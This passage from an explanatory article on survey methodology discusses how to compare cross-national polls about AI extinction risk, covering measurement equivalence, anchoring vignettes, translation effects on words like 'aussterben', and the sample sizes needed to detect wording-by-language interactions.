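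Testing the starting points works similarly. Suppose country A is half a point more worried than country B, and the three questions have units of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 on the original answer scale. If the questions are equivalent, the average answers should differ by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. If the last gap is 1.4 instead, that question has a different starting point in one country, and a researcher would check its translation. A poll with a single extinction question has only one gap, so a real half-point difference in worry would look exactly like a half-point difference in starting points, however many people the pollster interviewed.

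Adding questions to an extinction poll would help only if they measured the same thing. Questions about likelihood, worry and priority would make a poor set, because their answers can diverge. Three questions about worry would fit together better, but they could share an error. If all three used *Ausrottung* (extermination) in German, and this raised the answers to each by about the same amount, the shift would appear in the model as a real difference in opinion, and the questions would pass the test. A national habit of choosing high answers could have the same effect.

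In 2021 the psychologist Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues introduced a five-question scale of attitudes toward AI in German, Chinese and English. The scale groups the statement that AI will destroy humankind with statements about fear of AI and expected job losses. The researchers found a similar structure in samples from Germany, China and Britain, but this supports only the first level of equivalence, which is not enough to rank countries. The British sample had only 84 people, too few for a demanding test. Even if the whole scale had passed, its average would measure general fear of AI, of which the statement about destroying humankind is only one part.

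### Using fictional people to compare scales

Anchoring vignettes address the possibility that people use the same answer scale differently. Gary King and colleagues set out the method in 2004. Respondents read short descriptions of fictional people and rate those people on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads about the same people, differences in these ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

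An AI poll could ask respondents to rate their own worry and that of two people described to them, Eva and Martin, from 1 (not at all worried) to 5 (extremely worried). Eva sometimes reads that AI could end humanity, worries for an evening and then forgets about it. Martin thinks about it most days and sleeps badly as a result.

| | Respondent in country A | Respondent in country B |
|---|---|---|
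| Rating of Eva | 2 | 1 |
| Rating of Martin | 5 | 3 |
| Rating of herself | 3 | 3 |
| Position relative to the vignettes | Between Eva and Martin | Level with Martin |

The two women give themselves the same rating, but the one in country B is more worried, because she rates herself the same as Martin. Two vignettes allow five positions: below Eva, level with Eva, between Eva and Martin, level with Martin, and above Martin. The analyst compares countries by these positions instead of the original ratings. A respondent who rates Eva as more worried than Martin has no clear position, and many such answers suggest that people did not understand the descriptions.

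King and colleagues applied the method to political influence. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government more highly than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico held competitive elections and China did not. The order reversed when self-ratings were compared with ratings of the fictional people, because many Chinese respondents placed themselves below a fictional person who had no influence at all.

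The correction relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people described. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents understand a given description as showing the same level of worry, apart from random error.

Both assumptions can fail. In 2011 the economist Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested them among older people in England by comparing ratings of physical and mental functioning with more objective measures. Their main tests rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. In an AI poll, respondents might call Martin "extremely worried" but call themselves "somewhat worried" despite their own sleepless nights, because they consider themselves sensible. If losing sleep is a common figure of speech in one country, people there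 may see Martin as only mildly worried.

Vignettes also can't correct for translations of "extinction" that differ in meaning. If Germans read *Aussterben* (dying out) and the French read *destruction*, adjusting their answers with vignettes may put their worry on the same scale, but they will still be worrying about different events.

Another remedy for scale habits is to have people choose between options, which removed national differences in response style in one of Harzing's studies. Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with features assigned at random. People chose proposals to protect people's safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. The results still depend on the translation of "safety" and the choice of alternatives. A version about extinction could show how much priority people give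 the risk, but not how likely they think it is.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to test the translation of an AI extinction question would need at least two languages and two wordings in each. Suppose a pollster asks bilingual adults how likely it is that humans will "die out" or "be wiped out" because of AI, and randomly assigns each person a language and a wording. The figures below are invented.

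| Share calling it likely | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| "Die out" / *aussterben* | 50% | 44% |
| "Be wiped out" / *ausgelöscht werden* | 52% | 56% |
| Effect of the stronger wording | +2 points | +12 points |

If the pollster had translated "be wiped out" as *aussterben*, the same people would have looked less worried in German than in English, with a figure eight points lower. With *ausgelöscht werden*, they would have looked more worried, with a figure four points higher.

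The effect of the wording differs between the languages by 12 − 2 = 10 points. Statisticians call this an interaction. Estimating it takes far more people than a simple comparison of two wordings, because it combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. With *n* people in each of the four groups and a true share of *p*, the errors add up as follows:

variance of the interaction = 4 × p(1 − p) / n

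When *p* is near one half, this is 1/*n*, and the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 1/√*n*. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the experiment to reach that level 80% of the time, the true interaction must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. An interaction of size *d* therefore requires:

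d = 2.8 / √n, so n = (2.8 / d)²

| True interaction | People per group | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample. Weighting would increase the required sample further. If it raised the variance by half, detecting a five-point interaction would take 18,816 people.

A pollster could start with a more modest test, surveying 2,064 people each in the United States and Germany, the size of Public First's American sample, and splitting each sample between two wordings. With 1,032 people per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8.7 percentage points between the wording effects in the two countries, so it would reveal only a large problem. It also would not show whether Germans and Americans differ because of language or nationality, since people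 in each country would answer only in their own language.

Using bilingual respondents solves that problem, because the pollster can randomly assign the language each person answers in. With 12,544 of them, half answering in each language, the experiment could detect an average difference of about 2.5 points between the English and German versions. It should also include an easily translated question unrelated to AI. If answers to that question also changed with the language, the pollster would know that the wording of the extinction question was not the only cause of the difference in its answers.

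But bilinguals may react differently from the people who answer an ordinary poll. Flores and Coppock (2018) tested American political advertisements in English and Spanish. In two of three experiments, the Spanish versions raised support for the candidates by five points among bilinguals, whereas people who spoke only English reacted very negatively to them. Those advertisements also signalled which voters a candidate cared about, more obviously than a questionnaire would. Still, the results show that a language effect among bilinguals may not apply to anyone else.

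Germans who speak good English are also likely to be younger and better educated than average, and some will have read about AI in English. When they see *aussterben*, they may think of "human extinction" and answer as they would in English. The experiment would then understate the effect of the translation on Germans who know only the German word. A pollster could check this by giving the two German wordings to people who speak little or no English. With 1,568 people per wording, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect.
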